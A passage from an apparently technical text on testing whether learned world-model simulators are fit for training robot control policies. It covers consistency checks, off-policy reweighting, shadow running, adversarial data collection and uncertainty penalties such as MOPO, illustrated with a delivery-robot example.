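If a simulator predicts both position and speed, the position should change at the predicted speed. One can check this in any rollout, even one from a new policy that has no recordings. Singh compared the predicted angles of ANYmal's joints with their predicted speeds. Ranking the 97 simulators by the size of the mismatch gave nearly the same order as ranking them by their 100-step error under recorded commands (0.95). The two rankings agreed somewhat less when a policy supplied the commands (0.83).

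The same mismatch was no use for detecting when a rollout goes wrong, scoring 0.54 where chance is 0.5. Singh also tried to repair the predictions by forcing the angles to follow the speeds, but this multiplied the error at 368 steps by 2.3. At 50 steps a second, the relation between angle and speed is only approximate, so the repair introduced errors.

A simulator can satisfy such relations and still have the forces wrong. *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (Schäfer, Moller and colleagues, 2026) examines a world model of a two-legged walker, trained with DreamerV3. In the physics simulation, a slippery floor ruins the trained policy's gait, and its reward falls from about 650 at a friction of 0.5 to about 200 at 0.1. The mismatch between height and vertical speed depended on friction in the physics simulation, but was about the same at every friction in the world model's rollouts.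 The world model was given only five observations before each rollout, less than one stride, which may have been too few to show that the floor was slippery. Schäfer and colleagues also point out that a model in which everything keeps moving at constant speed would pass a constant-speed test perfectly but be useless for learning to walk.

Some developers instead check whether several rollouts agree with each other. *IMPLY* (Mehta and Baviskar, 2026) tested this with a puck that strikes an object on a table. It fitted a single mass and friction to the slides predicted at five speeds and used the remaining error as a score. A model with the true physics scored 0.005, and a stand-in model that ignored the object and always predicted a typical slide scored 0.006. The stand-in's error was almost as low because its predictions were all consistent with the same typical object.

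Mehta and Baviskar exposed the faulty model by adding two observed pushes of the actual object to the fit. The faulty model's score rose to 0.165, while the true model's hardly changed. They then gave a learned model, V-JEPA 2-AC, observed pushes of either the right object or a different one. When the score was computed without observed pushes, it was better with the right evidence for 52% of objects, which is close to chance. When it was computed with them, that figure was 73%. They ran these tests in a simulated scene, and the method needs a physics model that can infer mass and friction from how an object slides. But it needs only two observations, and the traces may already contain them.

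### Distance from the traces

This check applies to one policy in one simulator. The company runs the new policy in the simulator, scales each variable by how much it normally varies, measures the distance from each step to the nearest recorded state and action, and averages the distances. Dividing this average by the same figure for a policy known to work makes it easier to interpret. In Singh's pilot, the ratio was about seven for the policies that always fell.

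When the distance is large, the held-out error is weak evidence of how accurate the simulator is for this policy. The simulator may still be accurate in those states, and some tasks require a policy to go beyond the recorded traces. A small distance can be misleading too. A robot two centimetres before the edge of a kerb is very close to one two centimetres past it, but only the second is about to tip over. The calculation can also use only recorded variables, so if the log omits road conditions, fast driving on ice looks the same as the fast driving on dry roads that fills the log.

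### Running a trusted policy inside the simulator

If a policy already works in the target system, it should also work in the simulator. The company could run its hand-written controller in the simulator and compare its success rate with the known rate in the target system. Unlike a replay of recorded commands, this is a closed-loop test.

Singh trained simulators from scratch on 6 million steps from his physics model, then ran the original authors' policy in them. The table compares the simulator from his longer training run with the released model, on held-out data from the physics model. The last column gives the policy's reward for following speed commands, as a share of what it gets in the physics model.

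| Simulator | Error at 1 step | At 8 | At 100 | At 368 | Simulated episodes with a fall | Reward for following commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 0.122 | 0.149 | 0.354 | 0.718 | 0% | 87% |
| Trained from scratch | 0.087 | 0.124 | 0.280 | 1.616 | 39% | 47% |

The simulator trained from scratch was more accurate up to 100 steps, the length of the rollouts used in training, yet the trusted policy often fell in it. Singh trained no new policies in this version, but the policies he trained in the version from the shorter run did not walk.

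### Eighteen copies of a working simulator

Singh then ran a larger study, starting from the released model because it was the one simulator known to produce walking policies. He fine-tuned copies of it, briefly continuing their training on new data from his physics model, which was also the target system where he would test the policies. He varied the data, the learning rate and the number of training steps, and tested 18 copies. He trained two policies in each copy, and a third if the first two disagreed. A copy failed if most of its policies had a walking score below 0.15.

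| Learning rate | Fine-tuning steps | Copies tested | Copies that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Original | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Original | 80 | 4 | 4 |
| One tenth | 80 | 2 | 0 |
| One tenth | 160 | 2 | 2 |
| One tenth | 320 | 2 | 2 |

All 18 copies predicted the physics model better than the released model did at one and eight steps ahead, but only two did at 100 steps ahead. Policies trained in 13 of the copies failed. Twenty training steps at the original rate were enough to make the simulator unfit for training policies, even though they improved its short-range accuracy.

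To compare the checks, Singh ranked 19 simulators, the 18 copies and the released model, by the average walking score of their policies. Running the trusted policy gave the closest rankings. Its reward for following commands had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the walking scores. How much the simulator's five output networks disagreed about the next state during the same runs did slightly better, at 0.84. The correlation for 100-step error was 0.16, and eight-step error ranked the simulators partly in reverse. The three simulators with the lowest eight-step error all failed.

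Singh's results go further than those of Lambert and colleagues in one respect, because he produced 13 models that predicted well and controlled badly by ordinary training on relevant data, while they had to search for one. But his evidence for the trusted-policy check is weaker than the correlations suggest. Before training the policies, he fixed his main questions, which were whether 100-step error ranks the simulators by walking, and whether the growth of small differences or the joint mismatch ranks them better than short-range error. All of them came out "not settled". The trusted-policy comparisons were secondary, and their baseline was eight-step error, which is easy to beat when it ranks simulators backwards.

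All 19 simulators also came from the same released model. The more a copy had changed from that model, the worse its policies tended to be, and the trusted policy may have been sensitive simply to the amount of change. If so, it would be little help in judging a simulator built independently. The disagreement measure has another problem. The training method subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the reward, so more disagreement could make walking harder to learn even in an accurate simulator. The rewards for following commands differed by only a few percentage points among the 19, so a developer with a single simulator would struggle to tell which values are too low.

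The check also needs a trusted policy, which a company building its first simulator may not have. If the company does have one, its behavior is probably close to what the traces already record. In the previous section's invented table of five policies, the simulator overrated the hand-written controller by only 4 points, so it would have passed this check with that controller, but it overrated the final trained policy by 42 points.

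Comparing success rates alone can hide other faults. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same fixed policies in seven world models and in the environments they represent, and compared how and when the policies failed. In one example, the policy dropped a cloth in the real run but reached for the basket in the generated run. Both counted as failures, so the success rates would agree. The paper also looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving an object, that sharply reduced a policy's success in RoboTwin, a physics simulation. In 95.2% of these comparisons, the world models understated the drop in success. If the company has old trials of its trusted policy that include failures, it should check that the simulator reproduces those failures too.

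### Reweighting old traces

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates a new policy's value from traces that another policy produced. The basic method needs no simulator. It gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would choose more often than the logging policy did. If trace $i$ contains state $s_i$, action $a_i$ and reward $r_i$, and $\mu$ is the logging policy, the estimate for a single decision is

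$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i r_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid s_i)}.$$

In the earlier shortcut example, the logging policy took the shortcut once in a thousand decisions, and the simulator predicted a payment of 0.9 where the true payment was 0. About ten of 10,000 traces will contain the shortcut. For a new policy that always takes the shortcut, each of these has a weight of $1/0.001=1{,}000$, and every safe action has a weight of zero. Since none of the shortcuts paid anything, the estimate is 0, and the company can see that the simulator's prediction of 0.9 is wrong.

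The estimate rests on very few traces. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) recommends calculating the *effective sample size*,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is 10 in this case. Ten identical results are convincing, but if a shortcut sometimes paid 1 and sometimes 0, five successes in ten would leave a 95% interval for the success rate of about 24% to 76%.

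If the logging policy never took the shortcut, every weight is zero and so is the estimate, as *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes for logs that hold only actions the new policy would avoid. Zero is correct here, but the estimate would still be zero if the shortcut's true reward were 1. The company can detect the problem by averaging the weights. The average should be close to 1, but it is 0 here because the traces contain none of the new policy's actions. The kerb route has the same problem. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) discusses forbidding all actions that the logging policy never took, which would make the estimate valid but would also rule out any unrecorded action that is truly better.

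The method also needs the probabilities of the recorded actions. A human driver cannot log these as a program that chooses at random can, so the company would have to estimate them from the traces. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) warns that such estimates may stay wrong even with unlimited data if the record leaves out part of what the logging policy observed. In the earlier example of the unrecorded ice, reweighting would predict that a policy that always drives fast slips on 2% of its trips, while the true figure is 9.6%.

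For a policy that makes many decisions, the weight of a trace is the product of the ratios at every step. If the new policy is twice as likely as the driver to choose each of 20 recorded commands, the trace gets a weight of about a million. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the number of traces needed can grow exponentially with the horizon, so the basic method is impractical for a delivery of 20,000 commands. Weighting states by how often each policy visits them avoids the long product, and *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) gives conditions under which this reduces the growth from exponential to polynomial. The size of the policy change at each step also matters. In one test in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*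 (2019), a large change at each of 10 steps hurt the estimates more than a small change at each of 100 steps, even though the total weight was the same.

### Shadow running

In *shadow running*, the new policy receives live data from the target system and proposes actions, but another controller operates the system. The delivery company could run its new program on the robot while the driver steers. This would not be a trial of the program, even though the robot is in the street, because the robot would follow only the driver's commands.

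At the corner, the program proposes driving off the kerb and the driver takes the ramp. The company learns that the two disagree, but not that the robot would have tipped over. It also never sees what the program would have done next, because the following images come from the ramp. A program that steers slightly left at every step would also look nearly correct throughout, since the driver keeps the robot in the middle of the pavement.

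The missing outcome therefore has to come from another source. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes shadow validation for network controllers, in which a simulator or a cost predictor estimates what the proposed action would have led to. The risk score is the predicted cost of the proposed action minus the predicted cost of the action taken. If the company used the simulator in which the policy had trained, that simulator would again predict a smooth ride off the kerb, so the score would favour riding off it.

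Benchmarks that score driving plans from recorded scenes have the same limitation. NAVSIM, one of the most widely used, simulates the outcome of each plan, and its second version adds views from places near the human driver's path. But as *LaWanle* points out, a driving model never sees a view that its own plan produced. Such scores are still useful. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared NAVSIM scores with closed-loop scores for eight driving methods and found a rank correlation of 0.90. Some methods clearly changed order, though, and very cautious ones did well on NAVSIM but lost points in closed-loop driving for being slow or running out of time. In *Lao Siji* (2026), the version of a driving policy that trained longer on recorded driving had the lowest open-loop error in its family but added the most failures in which the car was at fault.

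Shadow running is still useful for finding faults that do not depend on the target system's response. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) used it to test software upgrades for robot agents. Of the faults detected before activation, 40% appeared only in shadow running and not in isolated tests. These included unstable retries that occurred only with live timing. The delivery company could use it to list the places where its program and the driver disagree most, and have a person review each before any robot moves.

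### Which checks can reject or accept a simulator

Without further assumptions, recorded data can prove that a simulator is wrong but not that it is right. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) defines a simulator as correct if it predicts the distribution of outcomes for every sequence of actions. It shows that because each recorded trace contains only the outcome of the actions taken, even infinitely many traces can leave several outcome distributions possible for a given sequence.

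The traces still limit those answers. In the ice example, the driver went fast on 80% of trips and slipped on 2% of these, which is 1.6% of all trips. Nobody knows what would have happened at high speed on the other 20%. If the robot had driven fast on every trip, the slip rate would have been between 1.6% and 21.6%. A simulator that predicts 30% is wrong, and the company can reject it without knowing anything about ice. The fitted simulator predicts 2%, which is also wrong but lies within the limits, so this check can't reject it. The driver never took the kerb route, so the limits there are 0% and 100%, and the check can't rule out any prediction.

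The other checks differ in how strongly they count against a simulator. If a trusted policy keeps falling in the simulator, the simulator gets even familiar behaviour wrong and is a poor place to train. An off-policy estimate far below the simulator's forecast is equally serious if the effective sample is large enough and the logged probabilities are right. Large prediction errors many steps ahead, or broken physical relations, are good reasons to prefer another simulator, but some errors don't affect the reward, as with the static on the television screen. A large distance from the traces shows only that the evidence does not cover the policy.

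None of these checks can show that a simulator is fit for training new policies. An off-policy estimate comes closest. Given many relevant traces with known action probabilities, it can support one particular policy to within its margin of error, without relying on the simulator. Such an estimate is least likely to be available for a policy that does something the driver never did.

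## Searching for policies that expose the simulator, and retraining on their data

Checks on old traces can't show what happens when a policy does something the driver never did. The company can find out by running such a policy in the target system, and it can use the recording to correct the simulator. Repeating this gives a loop:

1. Find a policy whose results in the simulator and the target system probably differ. The simplest candidate is the policy that scores highest in the simulator.
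2. Run it in the target system and record what happens.
3. Refit the simulator to the old and new traces together.
4. Start again with the refitted simulator.

In the delivery example, the first round finds the kerb route, which the simulator values at 12 points although its true value is −9. The company drives a padded robot off a kerb in a yard 20 times, and it tips over about ten times. A simulator that fits these attempts no longer predicts a smooth ride, so the next policy avoids the kerb but may take another overrated route, such as a short cut through a flower bed. A policy reveals only the errors it runs into, so a simulator with ten unrelated errors of this kind could need ten rounds. Training several policies from different random seeds may reveal more than one error per round.

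When the company refits the simulator, it may have to give the 20 attempts at the kerb extra weight, because they make up only 0.2% of the data when added to 10,000 recorded trips.

### What the loop guarantees

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this kind of loop in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012). In each round, their method takes half of its new data from the policy just optimised in the simulator and half from a fixed source of exploration, such as the careful driver. It then refits the simulator to all the data collected so far.

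Each of the two data sources corresponds to one of the two value gaps that limit the loss from optimising in a wrong simulator. The first gap is for the policy that looks best in the simulator, and the second is for the truly best policy. The policy that looks best supplies half of the round's data, so it visits no situation more than twice as often as those data do, and its coverage constant is at most 2. The truly best policy isn't known yet, so nobody can collect data from it. The exploration data therefore have to cover the situations that it, or at least some good policy, would visit.

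The guarantee also requires that at least one of the simulators the company could fit predicts all the collected data well, though not necessarily perfectly. The training algorithm must find a nearly optimal policy in each simulator. The fitting method must also have *no regret*, which means that over many rounds its simulators predict each new batch of data, on average, nearly as well as the best single simulator chosen in hindsight. This matters because a policy's data arrive only after the company has fitted the simulator used to train that policy. The guarantee applies only to the average over many rounds, so any single round can still go wrong.

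Without exploration data, the loop corrects only the errors that attract policies. It would never correct the grid-world simulator that wrongly shows the only gap in a row of obstacles as blocked.

### Aiming at the largest value gap

Dann and colleagues search for disagreement directly instead of waiting for a high-scoring policy to reveal it. They want the simulator whose largest value gap is as small as possible:

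$$\min_{\hat P}\;\max_{\pi}\;\big|J_{\hat P}(\pi)-J_P(\pi)\big|.$$

This *minimax* objective describes a game in which one side picks a policy with a large value gap and the other adjusts the simulator to shrink that gap. The formula uses the absolute value, so policies that the simulator underrates count as well as those it overrates. In principle, the search would therefore also try the opening that the simulator shows as blocked.

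Finding the maximum directly would require real trials of every candidate policy. Dann and colleagues instead estimate the simulator's error one step at a time, using a second network called a *critic*. The critic $D$ takes a state, an action and a next state, and returns a number. Training makes this number high for next states that really occurred and low for those that the simulator predicted. The only restriction is that the number may not change by more than the distance between two next states. The simulator's error is the largest difference in average scores that a critic can achieve under this restriction:

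$$W(s,a)=\max_{D}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[D(s,a,s')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P}\big[D(s,a,s')\big]\Big).$$

This is the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance the predicted outcomes would have to move to match the real ones. If the robot always ends up five centimetres to the left of its predicted position, the distance is five centimetres. This measure suits physical robots better than the misplaced share of probability used earlier, because it distinguishes small misses from large ones.

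The link to the value gap follows from the equality derived earlier, which writes the gap as a sum of one-step errors $e(s,a)$. If the simulator's value of a state changes by at most $L$ points per unit of distance, the size of $e(s,a)$ is at most $L\,W(s,a)$, so

$$\big|J_{\hat P}(\pi)-J_P(\pi)\big|\le\gamma L\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,W(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where the states come from the target system. The expectation on the right is the value that the policy would have if its reward at each step were the simulator's prediction error. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore search for a policy with a large total error by running in the target system and using $W$ as its reward.

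Dann and colleagues prove only an upper bound, although they call this result a duality. A policy can encounter large prediction errors and still have no value gap. For example, if a simulator leaves out the static on a television screen, $W$ is large whenever the screen is in view, so the search could waste its trials on policies that look at the screen.

The bound can also be very loose. In a simulator that predicts falls correctly, the value drops steeply at the edge of a kerb. If it drops by 40 points over four centimetres, $L$ is at least 1,000 points per metre, and a prediction error of one centimetre at a single step permits a value gap of about 10 points. To derive a finite $L$, Dann and colleagues assume, among other things, that the policy and simulator together enlarge small differences by at most a factor of $1/\gamma$ per step. With $\gamma=0.99$, this limits growth to about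 1% per step, which a toppling robot would probably exceed.

### Wind in a narrow passage

Dann and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that has to cross a square with sides one unit long. It starts near the left edge, halfway up. A wall divides the square down the middle, with a gap 0.1 units high at the agent's starting height. The agent can move at most 0.1 units per step in each direction, but wind in the gap and just in front of it pushes the agent down by 0.05 units per step.

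The first simulator learns from random movements that start at points all over the square. If the windy patch is about as wide as the gap is high, it covers only 1% of the square, so few of these movements pass through it. The simulator predicts the wind badly. In such a simulator, flying straight through the middle of the gap looks safe, but one real step in the wind would use up all the clearance below the agent.

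After this first fit, the critic's error estimates are highest along the wall and in the windy patch, so the next rounds collect much of their data in front of the gap. The final simulator predicts the downward push, so a policy trained in it could learn to steer upwards against the wind. The example shows how the search chooses its data, but the published results include only maps of errors and predicted movements, without success rates for trained policies.

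### Results on simulated machines

The same researchers then applied the search to the five simulated machines mentioned earlier, whose starting data under-represented sensitive conditions such as ground contact. The table compares simulators trained only on these data with simulators also trained on data from the search. Results are averaged over five runs.

| Machine | Error in sensitive conditions: starting data, with search | Error over all conditions: starting data, with search |
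|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.178, 0.081 | 0.055, 0.076 |
| Reaching arm | 0.154, 0.100 | 0.108, 0.080 |
| Hopper | 0.140, 0.075 | 0.100, 0.068 |
| Swimmer | 0.383, 0.205 | 0.282, 0.184 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.235, 0.135 | 0.232, 0.134 |

The search reduced the error in sensitive conditions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. The error over all conditions also fell for four machines but rose for the pendulum. Dann and colleagues attribute this to the network shifting capacity from easy conditions to hard ones.

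The comparison favours the search because only the search used new data from the target system. Almost any new data from outside the biased set would probably have helped. For HalfCheetah, the error fell by about the same factor in sensitive conditions as overall, so there is little sign that targeting caused the improvement. A fairer test would have given the other simulators the same number of new samples, chosen at random. The search could also set each machine to any state and try any action there, which is rarely possible with a physical robot.

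Concentrating too heavily on errors can make the results worse. In a separate test with the hopper, Dann and colleagues limited how much weight the refit could give the newly found samples. Raising the maximum weight from 3 to 10 increased the error in sensitive conditions from 0.077 to 0.119 and made it vary more between runs.

Another experiment tested whether policies trained in the resulting simulators worked in the target system. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, controlling a pendulum and reaching for a target. Each method could take a million steps in the target system to build its simulator. A new policy then trained only in the finished simulator, with no safeguard against exploitation. Policies from the error-seeking simulators came close to the best possible reward on all four tasks. Policies from the comparison simulators failed on every task except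 balancing the pole.

Both methods used the same number of steps in this experiment, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. But the method tested differs from the one in the theory. The search maximised an equal mixture of prediction error and task reward, because maximising error alone might produce data mainly about how a robot tumbles after it has fallen. The final simulator was also a separate network, fitted to the collected data by ordinary maximum likelihood, so the benefit came from better data rather than from training the final simulator against a critic.

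The comparison data came from a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that pursued only the task reward, and its policy had no particular tendency to visit states that the simulator overrated. Ross and Bagnell's loop would have been a more demanding comparison, because each new batch of data comes partly from a policy optimised in the latest simulator. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the explicit search for errors adds to retraining on data from policies that exploit the simulator.

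### Searching on a real robot

In all these experiments, the "real" system was itself a physics simulator, so a million steps were easy to collect and falls did no damage. A delivery robot taking ten commands a second would have to drive for about 28 hours to collect a million steps, while its program steered it toward whatever the simulator predicts badly, including falls and collisions. Dann and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes access to the target system. They suggest reweighting existing data when access is impossible, but they did not test this approach.

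*Beyond Conservatism* proposes a more cautious search for policies that learn by imitating an expert. The main policy performs the task and avoids situations where the world model is uncertain, so its recordings would not cover them. A second policy, the explorer, collects data there. The explorer earns more reward where several copies of the network predict different next states, but only if the main policy could return to normal behaviour afterwards. To estimate whether it could, the method runs the main policy for five steps in the world model, and a network trained to recognise expert behaviour scores the result. In a real episode of 500 steps, the explorer takes control for 15 bursts of ten steps, and the main policy acts for the rest.

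A delivery company using this approach would mostly record the robot correcting a drift towards the kerb rather than falling off it. Such recoveries are rare in ordinary remote-driving logs. However, the estimate of whether the robot can recover comes from the same world model whose errors the explorer is meant to find. If this model wrongly predicts that a robot with one wheel over the kerb can reverse, the explorer may drive it there, so the company would still need a person with a stop button.

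### One round of retraining in a video simulator

*WoVR*, the video simulator for robot arms, includes one round of the loop. Jiang and colleagues tested it on four groups of ten tasks from LIBERO, so the target system was again a physics program. The starting policy had learned from a single demonstration of each task. For each group, the researchers fitted the simulator to 1,500 attempts by this policy and trained the policy in it. They then recorded 1,000 attempts by the improved policy, refitted the simulator and continued training.

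*WoVR* raised the average success rate from 40.5% to 69.5%. With the same total of 2,500 attempts, WMPO, which keeps its video simulator fixed, reached 50.9%. Reinforcement learning directly in LIBERO reached 44.6%. The difference was clearest on the longest tasks, where *WoVR* raised the success rate from 13.8% to 35.8% and WMPO did not improve it.

*WoVR* differs from WMPO in other ways besides retraining. It uses a larger video model, modified to keep long videos stable, and starts some rollouts near the moments when the policy tends to fail. Jiang and colleagues tested several versions on two of the four groups, so some of these effects can be separated. The table also includes WMPO's average for the same two groups.

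| Training | Attempts used to fit the simulator | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 50.0% |
| WMPO | 2,500 by the starting policy | 66.6% |
| *WoVR* without retraining | 1,500 by the starting policy | 75.8% |
| *WoVR* without retraining | 2,500 by the starting policy | 77.5% |
| *WoVR* without rollouts from critical moments | 1,500 by the starting policy, 1,000 by the improved one | 79.7% |
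| *WoVR* in full | 1,500 by the starting policy, 1,000 by the improved one | 82.5% |

Another 1,000 attempts by the starting policy added 1.7 points, while retraining on 1,000 attempts by the improved policy added 6.7, about 5 points more. Even without retraining, *WoVR* was 10.9 points ahead of WMPO with the same data, so about two thirds of its lead on these tasks comes from its other changes. The table of results has no margins of error, and part of the 5-point difference could be variation between training runs.

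Jiang and colleagues also plotted success in both the video simulator and LIBERO during training, a comparison that many of the experiments described earlier lack. Before retraining, simulated success kept rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind, as one would expect if the policy was exploiting the simulator. After retraining, the two curves were closer together. This is good evidence that new data from the improved policy can reduce the value gap, although the two success rates don't come from paired trials. The simulated rate comes from training rollouts, some of which start partway through a task, so part of the difference between the curves may come from easier or harder starts.

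*WoVR* also raised the average success rate on three tasks with a physical Franka arm from 51.1% to 80.0%, with 30 trials per task. These results don't test retraining, because the researchers skipped that step on hardware to save effort. They instead recorded attempts by versions of the starting policy saved at different stages of its imitation training. This gave the simulator a wider range of behaviour from the start, but none of it came from a policy that had trained in the simulator.

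### Repairing a simulator with human judgements

*RENEW* tries to correct a simulator without new recordings from the target system. It is meant to show people two imagined transitions and ask which is more realistic. Someone who has never driven a delivery robot can recognise that it cannot pass through a wall. The question must be about realism, because someone asked which robot did the job better might choose the one that cut through the wall.

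Each answer adjusts the probabilities that the simulator assigns to the two outcomes. Suppose a robot drives at a wall, and the simulator gives a probability of 0.6 to passing through and 0.2 to stopping. *RENEW* treats this as a $0.2/(0.2+0.6)=25\%$ chance that a person would choose stopping. If the person chooses stopping, training raises this percentage, which makes stopping more likely relative to passing through. To ask fewer questions, the method asks mostly about situations where three copies of the simulator disagree.

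On ten-by-ten mazes, 1,600 answers raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%. The same number of answers about situations chosen uniformly raised it to 93.2%. Learning a simulator from scratch took around a million answers to match 1,000 recorded transitions.

A program that knew the true transitions supplied all the answers, so the experiments don't show how well people would answer. The environments were small puzzles and simple control tasks, and the main results measure prediction errors, not the performance of policies trained in the repaired simulators.

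Events that happen only some of the time are also difficult, because an answer shows which of two outcomes seems more realistic but not how often each occurs. Suppose a robot stays upright on 90% of drives over a rough patch and falls on the other 10%. A person who always picks the more likely outcome will choose the upright robot, and training on these answers will push the probability of a fall towards zero. The simulator could then have the same kind of error as one trained on recordings without falls. *RENEW* is better suited to removing impossible events than to estimating the frequency of rare ones.

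### When a search finds nothing

If the company searches for weeks without finding a policy with a large value gap, that is weak evidence that no such policy exists. Others can run and check a policy that a search finds, but a failed search may only mean that the search was poor. The bound from Dann and colleagues doesn't solve this problem, because it requires the largest total error that any policy could reach, and a search gives only the largest it found.

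Some errors produce no signal that could guide a search towards them. Suppose the simulator is wrong only after ten particular turns in a row, with four choices at each. Random driving makes those turns about once in a million attempts, and the prediction error stays at zero until the last one. A policy that trains in the simulator may still reach the error if the simulator's rewards increase along the way. It can also train for far more steps. Each policy in Singh's first robot study took about 205 million simulated steps, roughly 200 times as many as the searches in the four control tasks took in the target system.

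The search reward also determines which errors the search misses. A search that combines prediction error with task reward may miss errors far from competent behaviour, and one that rewards disagreement between copies of a simulator will miss errors that all the copies share. This is a reason to include policies trained in the simulator on the company's actual reward, using several seeds and more than one training algorithm. These may still miss some errors, but they resemble the policies the company intends to use.

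The company can test the search by planting errors in a copy of the simulator, such as letting robots pass through one particular lamp post, and checking whether the search finds them within its usual number of trials. If the search misses many of the planted errors, its failure to find others is only weak evidence that there are none. If it finds them all, the company has some evidence that it would find similar errors, but not that it would find subtler ones.

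### Why every refit needs a new test

Refitting can change a simulator's predictions everywhere, because the same network weights produce all of them. In the *RENEW* experiments, refitting a simulator of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, on 100,000 answers about uniformly chosen situations raised its error from 0.038 to 0.043, while targeted questions reduced it to 0.026. The harm was greater for Singh's fine-tuned simulators, most of which became unfit for training policies.

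A refit also leads to a different policy. If the kerb route now scores −9 in the simulator, the company knows it has corrected this error, but not what the next policy will do. So it should train new policies from several seeds in the refitted simulator and test them in new paired trials. The old exploiting policies are still worth rerunning in each new version, since a later refit can bring an old error back.

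If the company tests after every refit and stops at the first pass, a bad simulator is also more likely to be accepted by luck. Suppose that a bad simulator has a 10% chance of passing a small set of trials. If the company refits and tests ten times without improving the simulator, the chance of at least one false pass is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Confirming each pass with a second set of new trials reduces the chance of a false pass to 1% per round and about 10% over ten rounds.

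## Penalising uncertainty and shortening rollouts

Refitting a simulator on data from the policies that exploit it requires new trials in the target system. If developers can't run them, they can leave the simulator unchanged and restrict how the policy trains in it. The usual methods, which date from 2019 and 2020, are to lower the reward where the simulator's predictions are uncertain, end the simulated episode there, or keep rollouts short. All three are now common in *offline* reinforcement learning, where a policy learns only from recorded data.

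### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

The standard penalty comes from Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*. The policy trains in the simulator with the reward

$$\tilde R(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ estimates how wrong the simulator may be and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The justification uses the version of the simulation lemma that counts a policy's visits inside the simulator. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and $u(s,a)$ is at least the share of probability the simulator misplaces. If $\lambda=\gamma R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the penalty at each step is at least as large as any false gain the lemma allows, so a policy's penalised value in the simulator, $\tilde J(\pi)$, can't exceed its true value.

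Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest penalised value. For any other policy $\pi$,

$$J_P(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\tilde J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\tilde J(\pi)\;\ge\;J_P(\pi)-2\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t u(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where the states come from running $\pi$ in the simulator. The factor of 2 is there because the simulator may underrate $\pi$ by as much as the penalty, which then comes off as well. If $\pi$ is the careful driver, $u$ should be small along her routes, so the trained policy should do nearly as well as she does. The guarantee promises much less improvement if the better policies leave her routes, because $u$ is large there.

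The penalty in the theory is also severe. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, $\lambda$ is 99, so a possible error of 1% reduces the reward by 0.99, almost the most a policy can receive in one step. Nobody has an estimate $u$ that is certain to be large enough. Yu and colleagues therefore use a rough estimate and let the user choose $\lambda$. They train several networks on the same traces to predict the mean and standard deviation of the next state, and set $u$ to the largest standard deviation predicted.

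Predicted noise differs from disagreement between the networks, though later descriptions, including the one in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, often say that such methods penalise disagreement. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that the MOPO paper tried only the predicted noise, and that work from 2022 tested other measures.

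### When the predictors disagree and when they don't

Suppose the delivery company trains five predictors on its driver's traces and uses each to predict what a route is worth. For simplicity, $u$ is the standard deviation of the five predictions for the whole route, although real systems calculate it at every step. The numbers are invented, and $\lambda$ is 1.

| Route | Five predictions | Average | Disagreement | Penalised value | True value |
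|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 10.1, 10, 10, 10, 9.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Kerb, predictors disagree | 16, 14, 12, 10, 8 | 12 | 2.8 | 9.2 | −9 |
| Kerb, predictors share the error | 12.1, 12, 12, 12, 11.9 | 12 | 0.1 | 11.9 | −9 |
| Unrecorded path through a park | 19, 16, 13, 10, 7 | 13 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 13 |

If the predictors disagree about the kerb, the penalty lowers the kerb route's score below the ramp's and removes the false gain. With $\lambda=0.5$ the penalty would be too small to do this, because the kerb route would still score 10.6.

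If all five predict a smooth ride off the kerb, the penalty does nothing. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't help, because the predictors disagree equally about the kerb and the ramp, so both routes lose the same amount. Shared errors are likely when the predictors have the same design and learn from the same traces, none of which shows a robot tipping over. The problem is worse in the earlier icy pavement example, because every predictor fitted to that log learns that fast driving is safe, and fast trips are so common in the log that nothing makes them disagree.

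The penalty can rule out good options. The park path would have been worth 3 points more than the ramp, but the company has no recordings of it, so the penalty excludes it. From the predictions alone, the company can't distinguish the park path from the kerb.

### Gains and losses on benchmark tasks

Yu and colleagues tested the penalty on 12 sets of recordings from simulated running, hopping and walking machines. The penalty raised the average score on 11 of them compared with similar training without a penalty. The largest gain was for HalfCheetah when half the recordings came from an expert. Its score rose from 9.7 to 63.3, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. However, results varied widely between training runs.

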